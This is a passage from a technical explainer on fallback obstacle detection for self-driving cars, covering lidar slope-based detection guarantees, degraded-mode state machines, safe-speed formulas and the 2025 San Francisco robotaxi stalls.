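A car's bonnet is nearly level, like the road. Because the software compares slopes and not distances, the road label could spread to the bonnet from a neighbouring pixel that shows level road further away. The upright parts of the car would still stand out from the road, so this error is more likely to shrink an obstacle than to remove it. *FLIC* (2020), a related method, adds a height check to avoid removing car roofs and bonnets. *FugSeg* (2026) raises the more general problem that turning a point cloud into a range image distorts the relations between neighbouring points, which can make later processing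 unreliable.

The grouping step decides whether two neighbouring returns belong to the same object. Bogoslavskyi, in *Fast Range Image-Based Segmentation of Sparse 3D Laser Scans for Online Operation*, describes the test. If d₁ is the longer distance, d₂ the shorter one and ψ the angle between the beams, the software calculates

β = atan2( d₂ sin ψ, d₁ − d₂ cos ψ )

and joins the returns if β is above 10°. On Waymo's lidar, neighbouring columns are 0.136° apart, which is about 5 centimetres at a distance of 20 metres. A jump in distance of more than about 27 centimetres there makes β less than 10° and separates the returns. A pedestrian 2 metres in front of a wall gives a β of about 1.4°, so the software separates them clearly. A wall almost parallel to the beams can break into several pieces, but each piece is still an obstacle.

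Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss compared the groups with objects they had marked by hand in 30 scans. On 64-beam data, the method did about as well as a standard grouping method that was roughly a thousand times slower. Removing the road and grouping the returns took 13 milliseconds per scan on one core of a laptop processor. That is about a quarter of the time available at 20 scans a second, so a small backup computer could run the method.

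### The detectability theorem

The slope rule is simple enough that Bansal and colleagues could calculate exactly when it finds an obstacle. At a horizontal distance D, a beam that points ξ below the horizontal from a lidar at height H_L is at a height of

H(D) = H_L − D tan ξ.

Number the beams from the bottom up, and let r be the lowest one that hits the obstacle. Under their theorem, the software detects an upright obstacle of height h on flat ground if and only if one of these conditions holds:

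- h ≥ Hᵣ₊₁(D), which means that at least two beams hit the obstacle.
- Only beam r hits it, and the slope from the last road return exceeds the threshold: α_th < atan2( Hᵣ(D), |D − H_L / tan ξᵣ₋₁| ).

Two hits are always enough. If the slope from the road to the lower hit is a, the slope changes first by a and then by 90° − a. These changes add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, far above the 10° threshold.

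*Perception Simplex* prints r + 1 instead of r − 1 in the second condition, but its proof uses r − 1. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, also uses r − 1. An engineer who copies the printed formula would get the wrong heights.

For the lidar in the worked example, the theorem guarantees detection of anything taller than about 17 centimetres at 20 metres and 37 centimetres at 40 metres. A person lying in the road might be only 25 centimetres high, so their detection is guaranteed only within about 28 metres. Firm braking from 50 km/h takes about 19 metres, which leaves roughly 0.6 seconds to detect the person and react. Bansal and colleagues also use the guaranteed distance to calculate a maximum safe speed.

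They calculated that Waymo's real lidar can detect anything taller than half a metre within its 75-metre range. The result also holds for surfaces leaning at 60° and for objects that begin 27 centimetres above the road, as the underside of a car might. An obstacle whose surface rises by less than 10° is undetectable at any distance, so the detector may classify a loose sheet of plywood lying almost flat as road.

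In the worked example, raising the threshold from 5° to 10° increases the guaranteed height at 20 metres only from 15 to 17 centimetres. It also makes the detector less sensitive to measurement noise. Bansal and colleagues cite an error of 2 centimetres for a Velodyne lidar. An error of that size in each distance could make flat road 7 metres away appear to slope by nearly 8°. Without smoothing, a detector with a 5° threshold could mistake that road for an obstacle.

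The theorem covers only the simplified road-removal step. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the parts of Depth Clustering that reduce false alarms and draw boundaries around objects. Smoothing is a particular concern because it could flatten the sudden change in slope that reveals a low obstacle. Before relying on the guaranteed heights, an assessor should confirm that the software in the car matches the version in the proof.

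### Conditions for the guarantee

The theorem also requires the lidar to record a return from the first solid surface each beam meets, the obstacle to be wide enough for a beam to hit, and at least one beam to hit the road in front of the obstacle.

Fog, rain, dust and smoke can break the first constraint, and so can very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces. Bansal and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that cuts the lidar's range to a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog, which would reduce a range of 75 metres to 75 centimetres in dense fog. The rule is probably far too pessimistic, because it ignores how light spreads with distance, which limits a lidar's range in clear air much more than absorption does. A car would need ranges measured in each kind of weather.

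Obstacles are rarely too narrow to detect. The beam columns are 0.136° apart, so an obstacle about 5 centimetres wide at 20 metres, or 18 centimetres at 75 metres, spans the gap between them. A thin sheet standing edge-on can still fall between the beams.

Because the method needs a lidar return from the road, it has a blind region around the car. The lowest beam of Waymo's roof lidar reaches the road about 6.7 metres away, so the guarantee does not cover a child standing 3 metres from the bumper. Bansal and colleagues suggest using lower lidars for this region. Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss address part of the problem in software by not labelling the lowest returns as road if the slope there is 45° or more.

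### The test on Waymo's recordings

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes, chosen at random from the 202 in the Waymo Open Dataset's validation set. They counted an obstacle as detected if the detector overestimated its distance by no more than 10 centimetres plus 5% and covered at least 75% of its width as seen from the car. At 20 metres, the permitted overestimate is 1.1 metres.

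| Obstacles | Number |
|---|---|
| All vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects with labels | 98,224 |
| Beyond the blind region around the car | 93,030 |
| Posing a collision risk | 7,565 |
| Matched automatically | 7,402 |
| Unmatched, put down to errors in the labels | 153 |
| Unmatched, put down to one object split into two boxes | 10 |
| Remaining misses | 0 |

The automatic comparison alone matched 97.8% of the obstacles that posed a risk. The claim of no misses depends on the 163 cases that the researchers inspected by hand. In most of these, they judged that the label's box was larger than the real object or offset from it. Some cases fell just short of the 75% coverage that the test required, such as one with 73.5%.

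That explanation is plausible, since people draw these boxes and often leave a margin. But the researchers checked the boxes against the same lidar points the detector had used. If part of a dark or glass surface had returned no light, a correct label would also have looked larger than the object. It would have been better to have someone outside the team check the boxes against camera images. The researchers also inspected only the failures, so any label errors that made a poor detection look good stayed in the count of matches.

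The dataset labels the same object again in each frame, so the 7,565 obstacles in the sample include repeats. All ten split boxes, for example, came from one vehicle in consecutive frames. If all 7,565 obstacles were independent, finding no misses would mean that the true miss rate was probably below 0.04%, but if only 200 were different, it could be as high as 1.5%.

The scenes also did not test the theorem where it is most useful. Most vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists are much taller than the half-metre limit, so Bansal and colleagues expected no misses. A better test would add tyres, planks and people lying down, at distances shorter and longer than the calculated limit.

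### No limit on false alarms

Neither the theorem nor the test limits how often the detector reports an obstacle on an empty road. A detector that reported an obstacle at every point would find all 7,565 obstacles but be useless. Bansal and colleagues leave reducing false alarms to future work.

Even a low rate of false obstacles per scan can be too high. A lidar running at 20 scans a second produces 72,000 scans an hour, so if one scan in 10,000 contains a false obstacle in the car's path, the car would react to about seven an hour. Exhaust steam, spray from a truck or the start of a steep ramp could each cause a false obstacle, and some would last for many scans.

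In a simulated drive past a vehicle in the next lane, Bansal and colleagues found that brief false detections caused some extra braking but had little effect on the car's speed. One simulated scenario provides little evidence about wet leaves or blowing snow, so engineers still have to measure how often false detections occur on ordinary roads.

### A rule-based fallback that keeps classes

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of geometric fallback. The car normally combines the outputs of several learned detectors. When a monitor flags something in a camera image as unlike the training data, the car switches to obstacle detection that uses no learned models.

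The geometric path groups lidar points either by the distance between them or with DBSCAN, a method that builds groups from points with enough close neighbours. It then applies fixed size limits and fits a simple shape to each group, labelling rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians.

Keeping classes gives the planner more information, but it also brings back some of the risk that Bansal and colleagues removed. In one test by Aslam and colleagues, the monitor flagged a person lying in the road as unusual. The car would then switch to the fallback, but a person lying down does not resemble an upright cylinder. The software therefore has to keep any group that matches no shape and report it as an obstacle of unknown class. Size limits also need care, because a rule that removes small groups to reduce false alarms could remove a distant child.

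Aslam and colleagues describe the fallback as verified and safety-assured, but their tests do not establish this. They drove a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park and examined two monitors separately, without counting errors. The car made an emergency stop in both cases. They had not yet tested the switch to the fallback, so the study offers a design but no evidence of how many obstacles the fallback would miss.

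### What geometry can do without lidar

Both designs need lidar. They help when the learned detector makes a mistake or the cameras fail, but not when the lidar stops or keeps sending an old scan.

| Failure | Geometry from lidar | Geometry from stereo cameras | Geometry from radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned detector misses an obstacle in clean data | Finds it if it is tall enough | Finds it if its surface has visible detail | Finds most vehicles |
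| Cameras lost or dazzled | Finds obstacles as usual | No use | Finds most vehicles |
| Lidar lost | Works only where another lidar covers the view | Finds nearby obstacles in good light | Finds most vehicles |
| Fog | Shorter range | Shorter range | Finds most vehicles |

The simplest remedy is a second lidar. When the hypothetical car in the failure table loses its front lidar, the two side lidars still cover the road ahead up to 20 metres, and the geometric detector can use their scans. If they are half a metre above the road and have beams 0.3° apart, the theorem guarantees detection of anything taller than about 20 centimetres at that distance.

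A pair of cameras can measure distance without lidar, by triangulation. A nearby object appears at different positions in the two images. Its distance is f × B / s, where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the spacing between the cameras, and s is the shift in pixels. The software can then look for surfaces that rise steeply from the road, much as it does with lidar.

Bansal and colleagues note that a lidar's error grows in proportion to distance, while a stereo camera's grows with the square of the distance. With two cameras 30 centimetres apart, each with 1,920 pixels across a 60° view, an error of half a pixel in the shift between their images changes the estimated distance by 0.4 metres at 20 metres, 1.6 metres at 40 metres and 6.4 metres at 80 metres. The error would stay within the overestimate allowed in the Waymo test up to about 50 metres, which is enough range for a car that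 has already slowed to 30 km/h.

The two cameras have to be aligned very precisely, though. If one turns by a tenth of a degree relative to the other, the shift changes by about 3 pixels, and an object 20 metres away appears more than 2 metres too close or too far. The software also has to match the same spot in both images, which is difficult on a plain white trailer, in darkness or against low sun. An engineer could add stereo to the invented car through software alone only if two of its cameras had overlapping views.

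A long-range stereo method by Pinggera and colleagues detects patches on most objects. Bansal and colleagues consider it unclear whether that is enough to avoid collisions, or how well the method works when bright spots disturb the image. None of the stereo methods they discuss has a theorem like the one for lidar.

Radar can provide cruder geometry. The software can mark the position of every strong return as occupied, or use the Doppler shift to pick out moving objects. For example, a car driving at 30 km/h approaches a stationary object 20° off its heading at 7.8 m/s. If the radar measures 6.4 m/s in that direction, the object must be moving.

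Radar obstacle detection works best for vehicles. A pedestrian returns a weak echo and, when crossing directly in front of the car, has almost the same Doppler shift as a stationary object. A radar that does not measure height cannot distinguish a stopped car from a metal drain cover or an overhead sign. Software that discards stationary returns avoids false alarms from drain covers and signs but may also miss the stopped car.

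Proving a minimum detectable height for radar would be hard, because an echo's strength depends on an object's material and shape as well as its size. A lidar guarantee can be based on beam angles alone if every beam returns. Bansal and colleagues propose a combined model for several kinds of sensor as future work. Until one exists, engineers have to test a stereo or radar fallback on the road users it has to protect to estimate how many obstacles it misses.

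## Switching to the fallback and limiting speed

A fallback detector helps only once the car switches to it and slows to a speed that suits its shorter range. A small state machine, which is a program that is always in one of a few defined states and moves between them only when set conditions hold, can decide when to do both.

### Four states

The invented car from the failure table needs four states. In normal driving, it uses every sensor and travels at up to 50 km/h. In degraded driving, it uses the fallback detector and keeps to the limits in the table. In a minimal-risk manoeuvre, it drives to a stopping place, or brakes if it can't reach one. When stopped, it holds the brakes on and flashes its hazard lights. The figures below are illustrative.

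| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Degraded | The monitor reports a failure for which the table still permits driving, such as no front lidar scans for 150 ms |
| Normal | Minimal-risk manoeuvre | The table permits only a stop, as when one power feed takes out the front and right-hand lidars |
| Degraded | Minimal-risk manoeuvre | Another sensor fails, fog closes in, or the car has used the fallback for longer than its limit |
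| Minimal-risk manoeuvre | Stopped | The car is stationary in the best place it can reach |
| Degraded | Normal | The sensor has worked for 60 seconds, its self-test passes and the two detectors agree |
| Stopped | Degraded or normal | Someone has confirmed the repair, and the area next to the car is clear |

The table has no transition from the minimal-risk manoeuvre back to driving. A car that resumed its trip when halfway into the kerb lane would surprise the drivers behind it, and an alarm that clears within those few seconds is weak evidence of a recovery. If another vehicle is in the stopping place, the car continues to the next one.

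After the software changes state, the car still needs time to slow down. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 2.8 seconds and 31 metres, and until then the car is driving too fast for its remaining sensors. Braking at 5 m/s² shortens this to 1.1 seconds and 12 metres but increases the risk of being hit from behind. The software can use the last good scan to choose between them. If the scan showed 80 metres of clear road, gentle braking is probably enough, but if it showed a pedestrian 25 metres ahead, the car should brake firmly.

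### Why returning needs stronger evidence

A loose connector might cut off the front lidar for half a second every three seconds. If the car returned to normal with the first new scan, it would switch its detector and speed limit 40 times a minute. If it must instead receive 60 seconds of good data before returning, it switches to the fallback once and stays there.

The same delay would be dangerous when switching to the fallback, because a car at 50 km/h would travel more than 800 metres before reacting to the failure. The long delay should therefore apply only when switching back from the fallback.

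If the monitor produces a score, two thresholds serve the same purpose. The car might leave normal driving when a camera's contrast score falls below 0.4 and return only when it rises above 0.6. A score that fluctuates between 0.45 and 0.55 then causes no switching.

After an alarm, a minute without another alarm also gives less assurance that the sensor is working. With the middle setting from the earlier alarm example, a minute without an alarm in ordinary driving leaves a chance of about 1 in 100,000 that the sensor is degraded. An alarm raises that chance to about one in two. Because the monitor misses 1% of degraded minutes, one clean minute then lowers the chance only to about 1 in 100, and getting back to 1 in 100,000 takes two or three clean minutes in total.

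Even that assumes each minute is independent evidence. A connector that fails on cobbles may work on smooth asphalt, so the car should also check whether the cause of the failure has gone. Glare can end when the road turns, but a lidar knocked one degree out of alignment stays that way until someone recalibrates it. A sensor that has failed and recovered twice in one trip should probably stay out of use until a technician has examined it.

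The two possible mistakes also differ in severity. Staying at 30 km/h unnecessarily for 2 kilometres delays the passenger by about a minute and a half, while returning to normal operation too early means driving at 50 km/h with a broken lidar. To reduce that risk, the software can run the normal detector in the background, compare the obstacles it detects with the fallback's, and raise the speed limit only if they match.

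### Objects the car was already tracking

When the switch happens, the software holds a list of tracked objects with their positions and speeds. If it clears the list, it loses track of a pedestrian 15 metres ahead until the fallback detector has found and confirmed them again. It should keep the list and allow for more uncertainty as the last good measurement gets older.

Suppose a pedestrian stands 2 metres from the lane and could walk at 2 m/s in any direction. One second after the last measurement, the region of possible positions reaches the lane, and the car has to brake. If the cameras detect the pedestrian after 0.3 seconds, the region shrinks again and the car can continue.

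Failing to detect the pedestrian is weak evidence that they have gone. The hypothetical camera-and-radar fallback finds 80 of 100 pedestrians, so if the software was 95% sure that someone was there, one frame without a detection lowers that only to about 79%. Further misses add less evidence than independent ones would, because a network that misses a person in one image will often miss them in the next. The software can safely drop the track once the car has passed the spot, or once another sensor has measured the road behind that spot without obstruction.

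The most recent tracks may be wrong. If the lidar freezes for half a second at 50 km/h, a parked vehicle stays 20 metres ahead in the data while its true distance falls to 13 metres. The tracker corrects for the car's own movement and calculates that the parked vehicle is driving ahead at 50 km/h. The software therefore needs to store several seconds of tracks so that it can recalculate from the last data recorded before the fault.

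### Deriving the safe speed

The car should be able to stop within the distance at which it reliably detects obstacles. Let D be that distance minus a safety margin, v the speed, L the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. The car travels vL during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking, so at the highest safe speed

D = vL + v²/(2a).

Multiplying by 2a and rearranging gives v² + 2aLv − 2aD = 0. The positive solution is

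v = −aL + √((aL)² + 2aD).

The term −aL is outside the root. An engineer who copies the formula should check this, because putting the term inside can give a plausible but unsafe answer.

Bansal and colleagues use this limit in the design that contains their geometric detector. For a simulated car that has to detect the back of a saloon 75 centimetres high, they assume braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, and they calculate a limit of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. This corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21.1 metres:

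v = −0.075 + √(0.0056 + 316.3) ≈ 17.71 m/s.

Both assumptions are optimistic for a real road. A deceleration of 7.5 m/s² requires hard braking on a good surface. The assumed delay covers only computing time, and it is a quarter of the 40 milliseconds that Bansal and colleagues cite for their detector on a small onboard computer. A lidar turning 20 times a second also needs 50 milliseconds for each scan, the software may wait for another scan before it brakes, and the brakes take time to build up force.

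With a deceleration of 4 m/s² and a delay of half a second, the same 21.1 metres gives

v = −2 + √(4 + 168.7) ≈ 11.1 m/s,

or 40 km/h. With the −aL inside the root, the answer would be 13.1 m/s, and the car would need almost 28 metres to stop. In the original example, the same mistake changes the result by less than 0.1 m/s, because the delay is so short, so checking a program against the published figure could easily miss it.

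Weaker braking alone would lower the limit from 17.7 to 12.9 m/s, and the longer delay alone would lower it to 14.4 m/s. The state machine therefore needs a current estimate of the road's grip as well as the detection distance. On packed snow, with a deceleration of 2 m/s², the limit falls to 8.2 m/s, or 30 km/h.

When the invented car loses its front lidar, its side lidars can detect pedestrians at up to 20 metres. Subtracting a 1-metre margin gives a D of 19 metres. With the more cautious braking and delay values, the maximum speed is 10.5 m/s, or 38 km/h. The failure table sets a lower limit of 30 km/h, at which the car stops within about 13 metres, leaving some distance for pedestrians who move.

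Bansal and colleagues tested their design in 2,400 simulated runs, with starting speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and a vehicle in the car's path 10 to 100 metres ahead. In a third of the runs, they removed that vehicle from the learned detector's output, so the car depended on the geometric detector. At starting speeds below 17.71 m/s, the results matched those of a car that braked from the start. Above that speed, the car relying on the geometric detector crashed more often.

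These results support the formula, but a car that matches the ideal response can still crash. A car travelling at 15 m/s needs 15 metres to brake, so if it starts 10 metres from the obstacle, it crashes whatever the software does.

### Haze and fog

The lidar can miss an obstacle because too few beams hit it at that distance or because the air weakens the echoes too much. Each effect sets a maximum detection distance, and the formula uses the shorter one. In the simulation, the lidar has a range of 100 metres in clear air, but the gaps between its beams limit detection of the saloon to about 21 metres.

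By the rule of thumb from Bansal and colleagues, the lidar's range would fall to a tenth of its clear-air value in haze, or 10 metres, and to a hundredth in dense fog, or 1 metre. With a deceleration of 4 m/s², a delay of half a second and the simulation's 10-centimetre margin, the car could drive at up to 26 km/h in haze and 5 km/h in dense fog.

The rule comes from the share of light that survives a distance R, which is exp(−σR). Bansal and colleagues assume that a lidar always needs the same share of light to survive, so R must shrink as σ grows. They set σ to 0.1 for clear air, 1 for haze and 10 for fog, presumably per kilometre.

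On that scale, clear air removes about 2% of the light over 100 metres and back. The light also spreads as it travels, which weakens the echo roughly with the square of the distance. Including this in the calculation changes the range in the same fog from 1 metre to about 57 metres.

That figure is probably too high for real fog, because the droplets also send back false echoes. Denser fog is common, and at a visibility of 50 metres the same calculation gives only about 20 metres. Until engineers measure the real ranges, including those for dark clothing and other poor reflectors, they could use the rule as a very cautious limit.

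### Obstacles that move

The safe-speed guarantee holds only for stationary obstacles that meet the detector's conditions, such as the minimum height. Bansal and colleagues note that it extends easily to obstacles moving away from the car. It does not cover anything coming towards the car or crossing its path.

At 11.1 m/s, the car in the second example takes about 3.3 seconds to stop. A cyclist riding towards it at 5 m/s covers 16 metres in that time, so the car would have to detect the cyclist about 37 metres away instead of 21. If it detects the cyclist only at 21 metres, it must be travelling at no more than about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h, to stop before they meet.

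A car travelling at 30 km/h needs 13 metres to stop, so it can't stop in time for a child who runs out from between parked cars 6 metres ahead, however long its detection range is. A degraded mode therefore needs a lower speed limit beside parked cars, based on how close a hidden person could be.

### Where to stop and who takes over

After a failure, the car can continue slowly, pull over, stop in its lane or hand control to a person. The best choice depends on the road and on what the car can still perceive.

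| Choice | What it requires | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Continue slowly | A fallback detector that covers the route | Missed obstacles for as long as the trip lasts |
| Pull over | A free space and a clear view of the way to it | Hitting someone at the kerb or in the next lane |
| Stop in the lane | Working brakes | A collision from behind, or a blocked road |
| Hand over to the driver | An attentive driver and enough warning | The driver reacts late or misjudges the scene |
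| Hand over to a remote operator | A working connection and a free operator | Delay, lost video or a queue of waiting cars |

If mud covers the right side of the front lidar, the car may be able to follow its lane but not pull over to the right, because it can't measure distances on that side. It may be safer for the car to continue slowly until it can stop without crossing the area it can't measure than to head for the nearest kerb.

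Stopping in the lane ends the risk that the car will hit something, but on a fast road it can cause a serious crash. A driver approaching at 80 km/h who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 83 metres to stop, so they could not stop in time if the car were hidden 50 metres past a bend.

The time a stopped car spends in the road also matters. If driving to a side street takes four minutes and a recovery crew takes 30 minutes to arrive, stopping in the lane is safer only if a minute stopped there is less than about an eighth as risky as a minute of degraded driving. This may be true on a quiet street for a car that has lost most of its sensors, but it is unlikely on a motorway.

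A car that hands over to a driver still needs a fallback. If the driver takes seven seconds to respond, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost 100 metres before they do. It needs to detect obstacles throughout, and to stop by itself if nobody responds.

### Waymo's backup systems

According to Waymo's 2020 safety report, the car pulls over or comes to a safe stop after a failure, depending on the type of road, the traffic and the extent of the failure. It can do the same in a sudden snowstorm and wait until conditions improve. Waymo also duplicates the data connections that control the vehicle, so that one broken connector does not prevent it from pulling over.

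Waymo's second computer is always running, so it can take over with current information about the road, while a spare that was switched off might need many seconds to start. The second computer only stops the car, so it corresponds to the minimal-risk manoeuvre in the state machine, not degraded driving.

Waymo's two descriptions of its independent collision-avoidance system differ slightly. In 2020, the company wrote that the system slows or stops the car if the main system "does not detect or respond to" an object in its path. Waymo's current technology page mentions only a failure to respond. The earlier wording includes the case where a learned detector misses a pedestrian while every sensor works, but the current wording leaves this unclear. The difference may be only editorial.

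Neither description gives the backup's detection range, its miss rate, or how often it has stopped a car. An assessor would need at least the range and the braking delay to calculate a safe speed.

### Handing control to a remote operator

In *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025) at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany present a state machine they designed for a parcel van with no driver on board. Its states are full autonomous driving, limited autonomous driving, remote manual driving and emergency stop. A remote operator takes part in most decisions.

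The van's software continuously calculates a safe zone ahead from its speed and steering. If more than a set number of lidar points fall inside the zone, the software requests an emergency stop. It also requests one if the camera image is not sharp enough, for example because of leaves on the lens or poor light. The remote operator then sees the live sensor data and chooses the next state.

If a rubbish bin narrows the road, the operator can select limited autonomous driving, which reduces the distance the van has to keep from obstacles. The van drives past by itself while the operator watches and can stop it. Afterwards, the van sends a request to return to full autonomy, but the operator has to confirm that the road is clear before restoring the original distance. This is another way to require stronger evidence for returning to full autonomy than for stopping, which the software can do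 without the operator's approval.

When leaves cover a camera lens, the operator can see them but cannot remove them, so the operator asks someone nearby, such as the postman, to clean the lens. The operator then checks the live image and returns the van to full autonomy.

Aniculaesei and colleagues built the state machine in a tool that can check mathematically whether it meets safety requirements. Such a check can rule out an undefined state or a forbidden transition. In arguing that the van stays safe during a handover, they also assume negligible delay between the van, its sensors and the control centre. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a van at 30 km/h travels 2.5 metres before the operator sees what has happened.

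The team tested the method on a one-eighth-scale model car and on a full-sized electric vehicle at a test track. When they put a translucent bag over the vehicle's camera, the software detected the obstruction and requested an emergency stop. They also drove the vehicle towards a stationary object at 5 to 20 m/s. After they adjusted the settings, the software detected the object and requested a stop "1 m before impact".

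Taken literally, that is too late, because hard braking takes about 1.7 metres even at 5 m/s and almost 27 metres at 20 m/s. The phrase may mean that the vehicle stopped with a metre to spare, but the team reports no stopping distances, nor any counts of false alarms, missed obstacles or slow operator responses. The tests show that the transitions work, but not how safe they make the vehicle.

The design also stops the van whenever its camera is covered, even if its lidars still work. Aniculaesei and colleagues plan to let the van switch directly to limited driving in some cases, which would bring the design closer to the degraded mode described here. They leave the handling of less critical failures to later work.

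### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in junctions and traffic lanes, although their sensors had not failed.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. During a power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day. The outage also caused a spike in requests, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed the cars to pull over and park.

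A queue of this kind can grow quickly. Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for its entire fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. Suppose each request took 30 seconds and 200 arrived every minute (both figures are invented). The staff could answer 140 a minute, so after ten minutes 600 cars would be waiting, and a new request would take more than four minutes to reach someone. A system that works well in small outages can therefore fail in a large one. The power cut affected hundreds of cars at once, much as a fault in a shared power feed can disable several sensors.

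The stopped cars created hazards for other people. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that one of the cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. CBS News reports 63 cases of cars stopped in junctions.

A Waymo representative told California's regulator in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". He declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In a filing to the regulator, Waymo listed two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand. That count leaves out any cars that delayed emergency vehicles but that their drivers went around.

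CBS News also reports that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with the company, whereas Waymo describes slow answers. More staff would shorten a queue but could not help a car without a connection. A car that could clear the junction and park without help would handle both problems.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. He thinks a car that waits for remote help by pausing in an active lane in a way a human driver would not arguably belongs at Level 3 of the SAE scale, not Level 4.

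Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Software that treats each car separately may not detect that one has to move before another can. He speculates that poor handling of the queue could have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. He wants companies and cities to plan together for lost communications, overloaded remote staff and blocked roads.

His point about the minimum standard is persuasive for a car in the middle of a junction. Waiting briefly for confirmation may be reasonable, but after a set time the car should carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre that clears the junction. Waymo plans to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but it doesn't address what a car does when it gets no answer.

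A similar problem occurred on 31 March 2026. More than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, some in the middle lane of a fast ring road with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). The police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries.

*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's servers, which triggered a minimal-risk response that stopped the cars where they were. Neither the police nor Baidu appears to have confirmed this explanation. The column also reports several rear-end collisions and says a draft Chinese safety standard would require a car to use its own systems to handle lost communications or failed remote assistance.

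San Francisco had more gridlock involving Waymo cars on 4 July. In a letter asking for statewide rules, Lurie cited reports that the manual overrides for emergency workers had not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Waymo responded that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and was working with officials on the lessons. Emergency workers need a manual override most when a car has stopped and cannot reach its remote staff, so engineers should test it with the connection switched off.

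## Misclassification when every sensor is working

The car leaves normal driving only when the sensor-health monitor reports a failure. If the learned detector gives the wrong class to an object that every sensor has recorded clearly, the monitor reports no failure. The car keeps its normal speed and doesn't use its fallback detector, even if the fallback would have handled the object correctly.

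For example, a detector might label a person pushing a wheelbarrow across the road in daylight as a bicycle. The lidar scans arrive every 50 milliseconds with valid timestamps and checksums, the self-tests pass, the number of echoes is normal and the camera image is sharp. Comparing the sensors doesn't reveal the error either, because the camera and the lidar place the object in the same spot. A more sensitive alarm threshold would only add false alarms, because these measurements look the same as those from any ordinary street.

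An adaptive network such as Grace-BEV does not address misclassification when every sensor is working either, because it shifts weight between sensors in response to worsening data. NHTSA's Tesla investigation concerns a different failure, in which glare, fog or dust impaired the cameras and a better monitor could have raised an alarm.

A car with mud on its lidar could therefore handle the wheelbarrow more safely than the same car with a clean lidar, because it drives at 30 km/h instead of 50 km/h and may use a geometric detector that ignores object classes.

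### From a wrong label to a collision

Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h and the person with the wheelbarrow is 40 metres ahead and 4 metres to the left of its path, walking towards the path at 1.4 m/s. The person and the car will both reach the point where their paths cross in 2.9 seconds.

The detector's box is in the right place, so the tracker can measure the sideways movement, but the wrong class can already cause errors at this stage. Bicycles rarely move sideways, so a tracker that uses a typical bicycle motion model may treat part of the movement as measurement noise. If the label changes from frame to frame and the tracker only links boxes of the same class, it keeps starting new tracks with no known speed.

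The larger error comes in prediction. A bicycle in the left lane usually continues along it, so the software predicts that this one will too. The planner finds no conflict and keeps the car at 50 km/h, which would have been right if the prediction had been correct.

If the detector classified the person correctly, the car could brake at once. It would need about 26 metres to stop, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 5 m/s², so it would stop 14 metres short of the person. If the detector corrects the label after 1.4 seconds, the car is by then about 20 metres away and hits the person at 27 km/h. If the software reacts only when the person enters the car's path, the car hits them at almost full speed.

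Many wrong labels are harmless. Calling a parked van a truck changes almost nothing, because the planner avoids both. For stationary objects, the dangerous errors are those that wrongly mark an object as something the planner need not avoid. The software needs a way to mark some things like this, because a car has to drive through steam and over dead leaves. But if it labels a concrete block as an empty cardboard box, the result can be as bad as failing to detect the block.

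### Why a wrong answer can have a high score

Engineers might hope that the detector's own confidence score would reveal the error. Many classifiers calculate this score by producing a raw number z for each class and converting the numbers into shares:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

If the wheelbarrow's scores are 2 for vehicle, 1 for pedestrian and 6 for bicycle, the bicycle's share is 98%. Subtracting 10 from all three scores leaves the share at 98%, although the evidence for every class is much weaker. The 98% means only that the object resembles a bicycle more than a vehicle or a pedestrian. Because the shares always add up to 100%, they can't indicate that the object is none of the three unless the network has a class for unknown objects.

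Other detectors score each class separately, so an unfamiliar object can receive a low score for every class. Low scores are not a useful alarm either, because detectors produce many low-scoring boxes in every frame, most of them on empty road or background, and the software discards them. It may discard the unfamiliar object's box too, resulting in a missed detection.

Training also encourages extreme scores. A common penalty for each training example is −ln p, where p is the score of the correct class. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 reduces the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010, so training keeps pushing the score up after the classification is already correct. The network may then give similarly high scores to objects that were not in its training data.

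Engineers can correct a detector's confidence scores on average by adjusting them until, for example, 90% of test boxes with a score of 0.9 are right. But the correction holds only for objects like those in the test set. If 1% of the boxes with that score contain unusual objects and the detector misclassifies them all, 90% of the group can still be right.

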